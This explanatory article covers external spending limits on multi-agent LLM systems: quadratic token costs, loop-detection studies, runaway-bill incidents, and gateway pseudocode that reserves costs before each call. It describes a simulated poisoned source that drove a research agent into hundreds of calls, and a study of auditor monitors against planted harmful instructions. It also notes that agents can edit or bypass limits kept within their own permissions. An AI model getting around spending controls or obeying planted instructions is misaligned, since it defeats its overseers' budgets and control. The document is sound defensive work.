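# External cost circuit breakers and human escalation in multi-agent LLM systems

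## How multi-agent systems overspend, and the terms for stopping them

An external cost circuit breaker is a spending limit on AI agents, enforced by separate software that the agents cannot change. When spending reaches the limit, the breaker refuses further paid requests and the work stops. In many designs, a person then decides what happens next. Vendors and engineers promote these limits because systems of several agents can run up charges by repeating steps, retrying failed ones and starting more agents while nobody is watching.

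### Agents, calls and tokens

A language model on its own answers one request and stops. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop to carry out a task. The model receives the task, requests a tool such as a web search or a database query, receives the result and chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or a limit in the program stops it. A call is one billed request to a model or a paid tool.

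Model providers often charge by the token, which Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes as a chunk of text that models process. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost less than output tokens, which it writes. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia lists prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

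In a multi-agent system, one agent, the orchestrator, often divides the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents, or workers. The sub-agents do the work and report back, and some can start sub-agents of their own. A run covers all the work on one task, including the work of every agent started for it. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, cites Anthropic's figure that its multi-agent research system uses roughly 15 times as many tokens as a single chat. A chat has no agent loop, so the number of agents probably accounts for only part of the difference.

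### Breakers, escalation and containment

In software, a circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it depends on. It has three states: closed, open and half-open. As in an electrical circuit breaker, "closed" means that the breaker lets calls through, and it counts the ones that fail. When failures cross a threshold, the breaker opens and immediately rejects every call without trying the service. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail. This keeps retries from overwhelming a service that is already failing, and keeps the calling program from waiting a long time for answers that will not come.

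A cost breaker keeps the switch and changes the measurement, from failed calls to money. The half-open state then needs some rethinking. A crashed service may recover while the breaker waits, but spent money does not come back, so the mere passing of time gives no reason to let calls through again unless the budget renews on a fixed date. Something else has to close the breaker. Commonly that is a person who grants a further sum. ("Circuit breaker" also names an unrelated method of training a model to refuse harmful requests, which acts on the model's internal states and has nothing to do with spending.)

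An in-agent limit is an instruction in the prompt or a check in the agent's own process. An external breaker works outside the agents' code and permissions, so that a fault in the agent does not also disable the limit. It often runs in a gateway, a service through which all calls must pass. A breaker trips when it switches from allowing calls to refusing them. Its two possible errors are overshoot, the amount a run spends beyond the limit before it stops, and false trips, which stop runs that were doing useful work.

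Escalation passes a decision from the system to a person, called the reviewer, whose ruling (stop, continue, change the task, or raise the budget) is called the adjudication. Engineers say that a system that waits for such rulings has a "human in the loop". An alert is weaker than escalation. Logan Kelly of Waxell, which sells budget controls for agents, points out that budget alerts notify people after the money is spent, whereas enforcement blocks further model calls until a human or a policy resumes the run.

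Both devices are forms of containment, the practice of limiting what a faulty system can do. Containment doesn't require knowing what caused the fault. A breaker that stops a run at $50 works the same way whether the cause is a bug, a badly worded task or a web page that an attacker has doctored. But the breaker limits only spending, and an agent can do a lot of harm without spending much.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

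A model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent program ordinarily resends the record of the work at each turn. In *The token cost of long agent runs compounds harder than I expected*, a post on the forum of the agent framework LangChain, a developer who runs an AI coding studio reports measuring 66 real coding sessions. The developer writes that at every step the provider bills for the system prompt, the message history, every earlier tool result and the new input.

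The growth is easy to calculate. Suppose the first input has s tokens and each turn adds g tokens to the record. Turn 1 reads s, turn 2 reads s + g, and turn k reads s + (k−1)g. Over n turns the model reads

ns + g·n(n−1)/2 tokens.

The second term grows with the square of n and makes up nearly the whole bill when a run is long. The table uses s = 5,000, g = 2,000 and Anhaia's input price of $3 per million tokens. It excludes output costs.

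| Work | Tokens read in the last turn | Tokens read in total | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 10 turns | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.42 |
| One agent, 50 turns | 103,000 | 2.7 million | $8.10 |
| One agent, 100 turns | 203,000 | 10.4 million | $31.20 |
| Sixteen workers, 50 turns each | 103,000 per worker | 43.2 million | $129.60 |

Going from 10 turns to 100 multiplies the cost by 74. In the fifty-turn case, only 103,000 of the 2.7 million tokens are new text, and the other 96% is text the model has already processed. A limit on the number of steps therefore controls cost loosely, because the last steps cost many times as much as the first.

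In practice, caching and the context window slow this growth. Caching is a discount that many providers give on text they have recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the full price, the fifty turns would cost as much as about 363,000 tokens at full price. That is a large saving, but the total still includes a term that grows with the square of the number of turns. The context window is the longest input that a model accepts. The agent in the table would fill a window of 200,000 tokens at about turn 98. From then on the program has to drop or summarise old text, and the cost per turn levels off but remains high.

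The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives a steeper example in its 2026 list for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, OWASP puts the cost of a turn at roughly $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. Under the formula, this five-hundredfold rise means that each turn adds about five times the length of the opening prompt, which is plausible if the prompt is short and the tool results are long. OWASP is concerned that no single request looks excessive or exceeds the rate limits, yet many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

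Adding workers multiplies token use and cost. If each of the sixteen workers in the table started sixteen more, the 272 workers would read 734 million tokens for about $2,200, and no agent would have taken more than fifty turns.

Outsiders can provoke this kind of spread on purpose. SC Media describes a simulation by Forcepoint, a security vendor, in which a research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept returning further subtopics. Without a recursion limit or call budget, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits and a breaker that detected excessive branching, it made one call for $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price per call, simulated the tool, and had not seen the attack in the real world, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but measure very little. Because the source was always poisoned, the simulation also cannot show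 how often the same settings would cut off legitimate research after one call.

Overspending can also happen without a fault. Mint reported that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months, and that the company now limits employees to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool. A breaker that measures only money cannot distinguish this kind of heavy use from a runaway agent. A runaway agent is more clearly wrong than heavy use, and easier to check for in code.

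### Loops without an effective limit

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, Hou, Wang and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for endless loops. Agents normally loop, so they count a failure only where a path in the program can keep leading back to another model call, tool call or agent and no firm limit covers that path. The projects are Python repositories on GitHub with at least one star, totaling 33 million lines of code. They exclude tutorials and the agent frameworks themselves.

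The detector, IAL-Scan, reads code without running it. It first translates each project into a common description of which parts repeat, which call a model or a tool, which add text to a growing record, and which limits exist. This step requires knowledge of agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. A developer may register a tool in one file while the framework calls it from another, so the developer's own code contains no visible loop. IAL-Scan models eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI.

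The tool uses the description to build a graph whose arrows show what can lead to what. It then looks for groups of points where every point has a path to every other, because such a group can repeat. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and it contains a costly call or a growing record, and it excludes familiar harmless cases such as paging through a list of results.

The remaining, harder step is to determine whether a limit covers the repetition. If a loop ends only when the model stops calling tools, its exit depends on the model's output, so IAL-Scan does not count it as a limit. IAL-Scan also does not count a limit in the wrong place. For example, a cap on turns inside one sub-agent does not stop an outer loop from repeatedly starting that sub-agent afresh.

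This procedure left 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that the surrounding code showed to be harmless, which left 74 reported findings. Two of the authors examined each finding by hand and confirmed 68 (91.9%), in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, a limit did exist but was indirect, such as a default value in the framework.

All 68 confirmed failures lacked a strong limit, which is nearly true by definition. Of these, 17 involved uncapped retries, 16 uncapped repeated tool calls, 14 conversations between agents with no turn limit, 9 workflow cycles, 7 messages that re-entered the system, and 5 delegation or evaluation loops. In LiteRAG, one of the affected projects, a planner requests a plan from the model until the program can parse the answer. The code silently discards parsing errors, so a model that keeps producing malformed plans keeps receiving the same request. A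 virtual-assistant template in NVIDIA's collection has a similar flaw. When the model returns an empty answer, the program appends an instruction to respond with real output and tries again, with a slightly longer record each time and no cap on attempts.

The frameworks already offer limits for these cases. LangChain can cap the number of iterations, OpenAI's Agents SDK can cap the number of turns, and LangGraph has a recursion limit. Hou and colleagues observe that developers may omit these settings, give them ineffective values, or attach them to code outside the loop.

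Forty-seven of 6,549 projects is about 0.7%. This is a lower bound, and it doesn't measure how often agents overspend, because the study included no observed runs or billing data. The study lists exhausted API budgets as an impact of 65 of the 68 failures, but "impact" here means what the code would permit.

Static scanning, as this kind of reading without running is called, misses several things:

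- Loops that the tool fails to recognise. By checking 239 places that two rival methods had flagged and IAL-Scan had not, the authors found seven more real failures. Loops that all three methods overlooked remain uncounted.
- Anything outside Python and the eight frameworks, and much custom logic inside them, such as a home-made scheduler or a stopping rule that depends on the meaning of a text.
- Lack of progress that only the content of the messages would reveal. Two agents can exchange fresh and well-formed messages for hours without getting nearer to an answer, and the authors exclude such cases from their scope unless the structure of the code gives them away.
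- Limits that exist and are too generous. A firm cap of fifty turns counts as a limit, and sixteen workers who stay within it still read the 43.2 million tokens in the table above.

The filtering step's results also vary between passes. In three passes over the same 340 candidates, the language model kept 68, 64 and then 60 of the confirmed failures. The comparison with other methods also calls for some caution, because it measured them against IAL-Scan's own list of confirmed findings and gave each method three minutes per project. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 50 of the 68, and a model that read files one at a time found 23.

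### The $47,000 bill

Many articles repeat a story about four agents, built with LangChain, that were put into production to research market data. In the story, two of the agents got stuck in a loop for eleven days, one asking for help and the other asking for clarification, and the bill came to $47,000.

The story comes from a first-person account on the publishing site Medium about a company called GetOnStack. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the account's author as the engineer Teja Kusireddy. Data Party THU republished a condensed version, still in the first person, as *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a summary by a maker of machine-learning tools, notes that GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such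 failures, that the account also promotes this platform, and that the claims about it lack independent validation. The news site Tech Startups later covered the story, on November 14, 2025, according to Goryachev.

Retellings of the incident added details. Anhaia notes that the Medium account mentions only four LangChain agents, and that Tech Startups divided them into research, analysis, verification and summary. In Anhaia's own version, the verifier asks the analyser to clarify "section 3.2", a detail that is not in ZenML's summary or the condensed repost. Kelly dates the loop to November 2025, but according to ZenML, the team spent six weeks building safeguards after the failure. If that is right, the loop ended at least six weeks before the Tech Startups article, which means by early October.

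The weekly costs in the account also do not add up to its $47,000 total. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which sum to $25,658. The retellings do not explain the other $21,342, which might come from a further partial week or some other charge.

At $3 per million input tokens, $18,400 buys about 6.1 billion tokens. Two agents taking turns with full 200,000-token inputs would use that many in a week at one call every twenty seconds. A loop could therefore produce a bill of this size, but Anhaia offers no evidence for the assertion that the number is real. Neither ZenML nor the condensed repost provides an invoice, a log or a statement from the model provider, and no independent verification has come to light. The story is best treated as an unverified account from a company with a product to sell, even though the kind of loop it describes is common enough in the code that Hou and colleagues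 examined.

A case from September 2026 has better support. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes it from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on the Google security firm's own field observations. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop, made more than 15,000 high-cost calls in less than an hour, generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a vendor blog post, adds that the firm provided financial services and that the trouble began when a formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty value in the ledger, after which the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction.

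Mandiant does not name the firm, so outsiders cannot check the case, and Mandiant also sells services to worried companies. Still, it claims to have observed the incident and was not using it to sell a budget limiter. The case involves a single agent, so it supports the claim that loops are expensive but does not show how much using several agents adds to the cost. The figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each. If a person had taken ten minutes to notice, the agent would already have spent about $8,000.

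Automatic refilling removes the limit that a prepaid balance would otherwise place on spending, as two smaller cases show. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes his own bill of just under $500. He had asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to revive an old project and then went travelling. The agent repeatedly reviewed the same data, and his account automatically added $5 of credit each time the balance ran out, sometimes more than twenty times a day. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Fortune, as relayed by Mint, that a weekend of coding with Claude cost him $1,000 on an account that refilled in steps of $1,000. He attributed much of this kind of spending to agents drifting from the task.

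### How common runaway sessions are

The most direct figures on how common the problem is come from a survey by the IT services company Cognizant (2026), published in November. Between August 27 and September 5, Cognizant questioned 250 "FinOps leaders", the people who manage what a company spends on cloud computing and similar services. All were directors or above, in the United States, the United Kingdom or India, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

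| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An agent session has gone beyond its expected cost or activity | 97% |
| A runaway session has had a material impact on budget or operations | 36% |
| The company has breakers for loops and retries | 32% |
| Most workflows have a defined point at which a person steps in | 46% |

Cognizant sells a product, AI Nexus, that is meant to make AI costs predictable, and it advertises the product at the foot of the article. The wording of the survey questions helps sell it. "Beyond expected cost or activity" covers everything from a few wasted dollars to a disaster, and a company that runs many agents could hardly avoid answering yes. The 36% figure, which represents about 90 people, is stronger evidence because respondents had to report a consequence, though each decided what counted as material. The survey also required respondents to have a clear view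 of their company's AI spending or its governance, so it is little guide to smaller firms or firms that have barely started. Although 72% of respondents reported going over budget on AI, Cognizant itself declines to attribute that figure to runaway agents.

Loop and retry breakers were the least common safeguard in the survey, behind access management and usage monitoring. Cognizant defines them as safeguards that automatically stop an agent stuck repeating itself. That definition covers both a counter inside the agent's own code and a limit at a gateway, so the share of companies with an external breaker on spending could be well below 32%.

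## Why a limit outside the agents' reach holds better

A company can cap the spending of an agent run, say at $50, in four places, and the cap holds better in some than in others. The company can state the budget in the prompt, add a counter to the program that runs the agent, send every call through a gateway that holds the only credentials (the secret keys a provider uses to identify whom to bill), or set a limit on its account with the provider.

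### What a trustworthy limit requires

Computer security has had a standard for controls of this kind since 1972, when James P. Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor. This is a mechanism placed between programs and data to check access. Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with it, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

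For a spending limit, the access to check is a paid call. "Always invoked" means that the system compares the money spent with the limit before any paid call reaches a provider. "Tamper-proof" means that the agent cannot change the limit, the running total or the code that compares them. "Small enough to verify" favours plain arithmetic over, for example, a second language model that judges whether the spending looks reasonable.

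| Place | Who can change the limit | What it can measure | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whoever writes the prompt; text that the agent reads later may also override it | Nothing, unless the model estimates its own use | A model that ignores or misjudges the number |
| Counter in the agent's process | Developers, and any agent that can edit the program's files or settings | Calls made by that process, and the state of the task | A crash, a restart, a second process, or code that bypasses the counter |
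| Gateway with the only credentials | The gateway's administrators | Calls from all agents and processes, but not how the work is going | A spare key, a paid tool that agents reach by another route, or a bug in the gateway |
| Provider's account | Anyone whom the account's permissions allow | All use of that provider on the account, but often not which agent caused it | Loose permissions, late billing, or spending with another provider |

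No place to put the limit fully meets all three requirements. A counter can be a few lines long, so it is the easiest to verify, but the agent may be able to reach it. A gateway is harder to reach, but it is much larger and therefore harder to verify. The provider's own limit is beyond the agent's reach, but customers cannot inspect its code.

### Budgets stated in the prompt

Models respond to a stated token budget, but not in proportion to it. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to solve a word problem step by step. It wrote 258 tokens with no stated budget, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. They call this rebound "token elasticity". Smaller budgets shorten the reasoning at first, but once the budget is too small to meet, the reasoning gets longer again. A budget fitted to each question did cut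 token use by 67% on average, with a loss of accuracy below 3%. A stated budget can therefore make a model use fewer tokens, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved school mathematics problems with a target length for its reasoning. It used 433 tokens when the target was 256, and 735 when the target was 1,024. The length depended mostly on the problem. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) compares instructing a model to limit its reasoning with cutting off the reasoning after a set number of tokens and making the model answer. The cut-off gave more direct control than the instruction.

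Those tests concern single answers. An agent has to spread one budget over many steps, and often fails to. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents used tools that each had a price, and their prompts kept them informed of the cost. GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks, and GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, in about 12%. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents were informed of their 5-million-token budget, but 21 of 60 runs used all of it and ended only because the surrounding software stopped them. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five frontier agents to predict how much more they would need and to warn when success became unlikely. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability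 and awareness of the budget.

The most careful test separates the effect of telling an agent its budget from the effect of enforcing that budget in software. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) used an open coding model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to repair each of 136 short Python programs four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts. Runs without an enforced budget had a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens that the model did not know about.

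| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated, not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced, not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 |

When the prompt stated a budget but nothing enforced it, the average run used six times its allowance. Most of the excess came from stuck runs, which a breaker is meant to stop. Stating the budget did little to reduce their number. Without any budget, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit the hidden ceiling, and 121 still did when a budget was stated.

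The unrelated sentence, used as a placebo, said that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. It raised the repair rate by 7.2 percentage points over silent enforcement. Announcing the budget raised the rate by 4.4 points over silent enforcement, which would have looked like a benefit of the announcement if there had been no placebo. Compared with the placebo, the announcement did 2.8 points worse, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 better, so telling the agent about an enforced budget brought no measurable benefit.

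The experiment was limited to short programs and small models, and the researchers could not afford the larger test they had planned on frontier models. The budget set in the experiment was also tight. Under silent enforcement it reduced repairs by 20 points, and a more generous budget would probably reduce them less.

### Counters in the agent's own process

A counter inside the agent's program can enforce a spending limit in the simplest case. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a single agent 30 times with a four-line Python counter, and the agent never exceeded its limit. Khan's much more elaborate budget mechanism, written in Rust, did no better on this task.

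But the counter usually keeps its total in the memory of one process. If that process crashes and restarts, the total returns to zero even though the money has been spent. Each additional process also keeps its own total, so sixteen workers in sixteen processes could spend $800 without any of them exceeding a $50 limit. Khan acknowledges that the Rust mechanism does not extend across processes either, and recommends a separate quota service for systems that serve many users.

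Saving the total in a shared database makes the total correct, but the check still depends on the agent's program. In *System Design*, a post on LangChain's forum, DeboJolaosho describes two ways it can fail. A tool that times out inside a retry block can keep the outer program looping while the step counter resets or fails to advance. If the program crashes, the counter is lost, but calls it had already queued may still run. DeboJolaosho provides no logs and is arguing for moving the limit to a gateway, so the post is an engineer's opinion, though the retry problem resembles the misplaced limits that Hou and colleagues describe.

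Software can also silently drop an option that a developer has set, so that it never takes effect. Khan collected 110 reports and requests about budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, and classified six of them as cases of dropped provider options. The collection doesn't show how common such failures are, because Khan looked specifically for failures and two people who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately on categories like this one.

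*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight agent frameworks and found that none had a built-in cost budget. Developers who want a dollar limit therefore tend to write their own, next to the code it is supposed to restrain. An agent that can edit files and run commands can change any limit stored where it has write permission.

Keeping the spending record outside the agent is only a partial safeguard if the agent has to check it. In *Has anyone actually solved runaway agent costs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes building the budget as a tool that the agent calls before each purchase. Another replies that a gate outside the agent's loop is safer, because a misbehaving agent can't skip it. That objection is sound because, even if the record is tamper-proof, the agent's program controls whether the check runs, so it may not run on every call.

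### Outside whose permissions?

A gateway closes these gaps only if agents can't make paid calls any other way. If a provider's key is still in a settings file on the agent's machine, the agent or a forgotten piece of code can call the provider directly, and the gateway won't count the cost. The usual remedy is to keep the providers' keys inside the gateway and give each agent a key that only the gateway accepts. The spending total then survives a crash of the agent, a second process draws on the same budget, and a call that bypasses the gateway fails because it has no valid key.

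A limit set at the provider is even further from the agents' reach. Khan rates such limits as the strongest within their scope, because no code on the customer's side can bypass them. Some, such as a maximum answer length, apply only to a single call, so they don't cap the total spending of an agent that can make any number of calls. An account limit covers every call but cannot add up spending across several providers. It may also stop the work of everyone who shares the account when it trips.

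A spending limit outside the agent's reach is of little use if the wrong people can raise it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer at OX Security, a security company, accidentally spent its monthly budget for the AI coding tool Cursor within hours. After receiving a notice that he had exceeded the limit, he opened his user settings and found that he could raise it for the whole organisation to more than $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator received no notification of the change. Cursor's documentation mentioned only administrators as able to raise the limit, so most readers would assume that nobody else could.

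The limit was on the vendor's servers rather than the developer's laptop, but the person it was meant to restrain still had permission to change it. An agent often runs under a person's login, so it may be able to change whatever that person can. An external limit therefore has to be outside the permissions of the agent, the user whose login it uses, and anyone else whose spending the limit covers. Someone must still be able to raise the limit, but it should be someone who isn't spending the money.

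The account comes from OX, which sells security products, and concerns the default settings at the time. OX made a similar complaint about Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives access to many models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) replied that this was not a security issue, since customers have tools for managing their spending and decide who may change the quotas. If AWS is right, whether a Bedrock quota is within a user's reach depends on the permissions the customer has set.

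### A limit that existed only on paper

Keeping a limit out of the agent's reach protects it from tampering but does not guarantee that it works. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe such a failure in software they had built. Their program, a harness, starts an agent on a task, checks the result with a separate test and starts another attempt if the test fails. Each task has a manifest, a settings file that includes a time limit for the whole run.

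All 69 manifests in the catalogue set a time ceiling. The harness validated the ceiling when it loaded each manifest, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards. But it compared the ceiling with the clock only at the start of each attempt, so the harness could not detect when a running attempt passed the ceiling.

A task with a ceiling of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. A default timeout of 300 seconds in the component that launches the agent finally stopped it, a limit that the manifest did not mention. The researchers had already written a correct mathematical proof that every run must end, but it concerned the number of attempts, not how long each one could take.

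Nobody had noticed the gap because the tests used a simple stand-in agent that finished an attempt in about 0.4 seconds. It could never reach a time limit of a minute or more, so the tests passed whether or not the harness enforced the limit.

Enforcing the ceiling revealed a second mistake. Of the 69 manifests, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds per attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by real agents from four providers and found a median of 48.3 seconds and a maximum of 270.6. Under an enforced ceiling, real agents would have run out of time during their first or second attempt. The limits had been unusable from the start, but nobody had a reason to check them while they weren't enforced.

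The fix was small. The harness now calculates the remaining time just before starting the agent, and the component that launches the agent waits no longer than that.

In Anderson's terms, the ceiling failed the requirement that a check always run. The agent had not tampered with anything, and moving the ceiling to a different machine would not have helped. A cost limit can fail the same way if software compares it with spending only every few minutes. At the pace of Mandiant's accounting agent, a run would spend more than $4,000 between checks five minutes apart.

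Bhardwaj and colleagues propose asking of any declared limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If none does, they consider the limit a label. In their own harness, deleting the enforcement now lets a run with a 2-second ceiling continue for 60.1 seconds, and a test fails.

The same test is easy to build for a cost breaker. A developer connects the breaker to a fake model that reports a high price for each call, sets the limit to one dollar, starts a loop and checks that the calls stop. The developer then removes the enforcement and runs the test again, and this time it should fail. The second run exposes a test whose fake agent never reaches the limit, because such a test passes with or without enforcement, as it did with the 0.4-second stand-in.

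In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, enforcing a budget reduced token use far more than stating it in the prompt did. Without enforcement, runs averaged 10,088 tokens when the prompt omitted the budget and 9,281 when it included it. When the budget was both stated and enforced, the average was 609.

*Bounded Loops* is an unreviewed preprint about its authors' own system, and the limit it describes was on time rather than cost. Still, the finding counts against their own work, so they had little reason to exaggerate it. They also found the same pattern elsewhere in the harness. One limit was supposed to stop an agent after several attempts without progress, but it could not fire because six components compared the agent's files with a snapshot that none of them refreshed. Once the files had changed, every later attempt looked productive.

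### Rules that advise and rules that stop

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) measures the difference between raising an objection and acting on it, though for a different problem. It tests defences against harmful instructions that an outsider has planted in an agent's plan. An auditor, itself a language model, reviewed each plan and could raise a safety flag. Wang compared two settings that differed only in what happened after a flag. In the advisory setting, the controller (the part of the agent program that carries out the plan) logged the flag and carried on, while in the enforced setting, any flag ended the run.

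Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of 203 advisory runs and in 10.8% of 194 enforced runs, a 4.5-fold reduction. Among five commercial models, the enforced rate was between 0 and 2%. Enforcement seldom stopped harmless work. Each of the five models also ran 50 benign tasks, and the controller wrongly stopped 4 of these 250 runs (1.6%), at most one per model. With so few errors, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

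Enforcement helped much less when the controller couldn't interpret the model's flags. On AgentDojo, an independent set of test tasks, enforcement reduced the success rate of attacks on Grok-4 only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the model often worded its flags in a form the controller couldn't read. Wang's theory also predicts that nearly all attacks succeed when flags are only advisory, but fewer than half did. Wang attributes the difference to runs that stopped by themselves.

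The study supports external cost breakers only by analogy, because it measured blocked attacks, not spending. A breaker should be able to act on its signal more easily, since any program can compare a cost total with a limit, whereas the study's flag was a model's written opinion. The low rate of false alarms doesn't carry over, because it reflects how often an auditor objected to harmless plans, while a budget's false trips depend on how tightly someone sets it. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, silent enforcement cut off 253 of 544 runs.

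Wang's stop switch was in the agent's own controller. The result is evidence that a rule should be able to stop a run, but it doesn't show whether the rule works better from outside the agent.

### What limits inside the agent do better

One argument for limits inside the agent is that a gateway has access only to requests and prices, so it can't distinguish an agent one call away from finishing a report from one that has been repeating the same question all night. A limit in the agent's program can take the state of the task into account, for example by skipping an optional search, switching to a cheaper model, or saving the work and writing a summary before the money runs out. When a gateway refuses a call, the agent's program receives an error, possibly halfway through changing a set of files, and the work so far may be lost unless a developer has planned for that error.

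The damage a hard stop does varies with the task. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the repair rate fell by 20 points. In *Agent in a Bottle*, by contrast, the researchers reran the 21 runs that had exhausted their budget and let them continue past it. Some agents improved substantially, but the number of runs that fell clearly short of what the underlying model could do on its own dropped only from 48 to 47 out of 60.

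Ye and Tan distinguish hard constraints, which end the run, from soft ones, which let it continue in a reduced form. They accept that a prompt alone cannot enforce a strict limit, but still recommend showing agents their remaining budget so that the agents can be brief when it is low and explore when it is ample. In the placebo experiment, however, telling an untrained model about its budget produced no gain, even in a variant that reported the remaining tokens at every turn.

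Training may help agents stay within budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small Qwen models with rewards that fell when the agent overspent. In one version, any run over budget scored −1, even if it had solved the task. The agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. They stayed within budget more often, and solved more tasks within it, than untrained models or models trained only to succeed. The improvement carried over to budget sizes not used in training. A fixed penalty for any overspending generally produced the best compliance, while a penalty that grew smoothly with the excess more often produced the most successes within budget.

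This is the best evidence against dismissing in-agent limits, and it suggests that agents will handle budgets better in the future. But it describes only a tendency, and a company that cannot afford to lose more than $50 on a run needs a limit that holds in the worst case, including when the model behaves in a way its training did not cover.

In-agent limits are also easy to run. Khan's four-line counter needs no extra server, adds no noticeable delay and can't take the whole company's agents offline if it breaks. For one agent in one process, with a developer watching and a small prepaid balance that does not refill, a gateway would add cost and complexity but little extra protection.

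Where to put a limit depends on which kind of failure a company is trying to prevent. A budget in the prompt can save money by shortening answers, but it should not count as a limit. A counter in the agent's process suits decisions that depend on the task, such as when to stop retrying or start writing up, and it can leave the work in a usable state. A gateway is the better place to cap a run's total spending, because it keeps one total throughout, whereas a crash or restart can erase the agent's counter and each extra process starts its own. The account limit covers spending that bypasses the gateway, such as calls made with a leaked key or by a team that never connected to it.

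The agent program's own limit and the gateway's limit work best together when the program's is lower. If the program begins to wind down at $40 and the gateway refuses calls at $50, a healthy run can finish its work in an orderly way, and the gateway still stops a run that fails to wind down.

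## How an external breaker meters calls and refuses them

A gateway that caps a run at $50 has to allow or refuse each call before anyone knows what the call will cost. If it counts only past spending, parallel calls can push the run over the cap. If it instead reserves the most that each call could cost, it holds back money that the run could have used.

### One call through the gateway

The pseudocode below follows a single call. For each run, the gateway stores a spending limit, the amount spent so far, and the amount reserved for calls still in progress.

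```
when a call arrives:
    run = find_run(call)                    # no known run: refuse
    c = input_tokens * input_price + output_cap * output_price

    atomically:
        if spent[run] + reserved[run] + c > limit[run]:
            refuse the call and stop here
        reserved[run] += c

    reply = forward(call, output_cap)
    a = actual_cost(reply)                  # no usage report: a = c

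    atomically:
        reserved[run] -= c
        spent[run]    += a
```

The gateway first identifies the run to determine which totals to check. It then calculates c, the most the call could cost. It checks the totals and makes the reservation in one atomic step, so no other call can read or change the totals until both are done.

Suppose a run has $1 left and two calls arrive together, each costing up to $0.80. If the gateway checked both calls before reserving any money, both would pass and the run could spend $1.60. If it checks and reserves in one atomic step, the first call reserves $0.80 and the second fails the check because only $0.20 is left. Companies often run several copies of a gateway, so the copies have to share one set of totals.

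When the call ends, the provider reports how many tokens the call used. The gateway calculates the actual cost, a, and replaces the reservation with it. If the connection breaks before the report arrives, it is safest to record the full maximum, because the provider may still charge for the work. Anthropic's gateway for Claude apps instead bills the text already delivered at about four characters per token, so that a program can't avoid a cap by disconnecting early. Anthropic calls this a floor estimate, so the true cost may be higher.

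LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, reserves each request's estimated maximum cost by default, according to its *Budgets, Rate Limits*. It rejects a request if the reservation would exceed the budget, and records the actual cost after the response.

### Why the cost is unknown until the call ends

A gateway can count the input tokens before it forwards a call, but the number of output tokens isn't known until the model finishes its answer. The gateway also can't reliably predict how much of the input the provider has cached and will discount.

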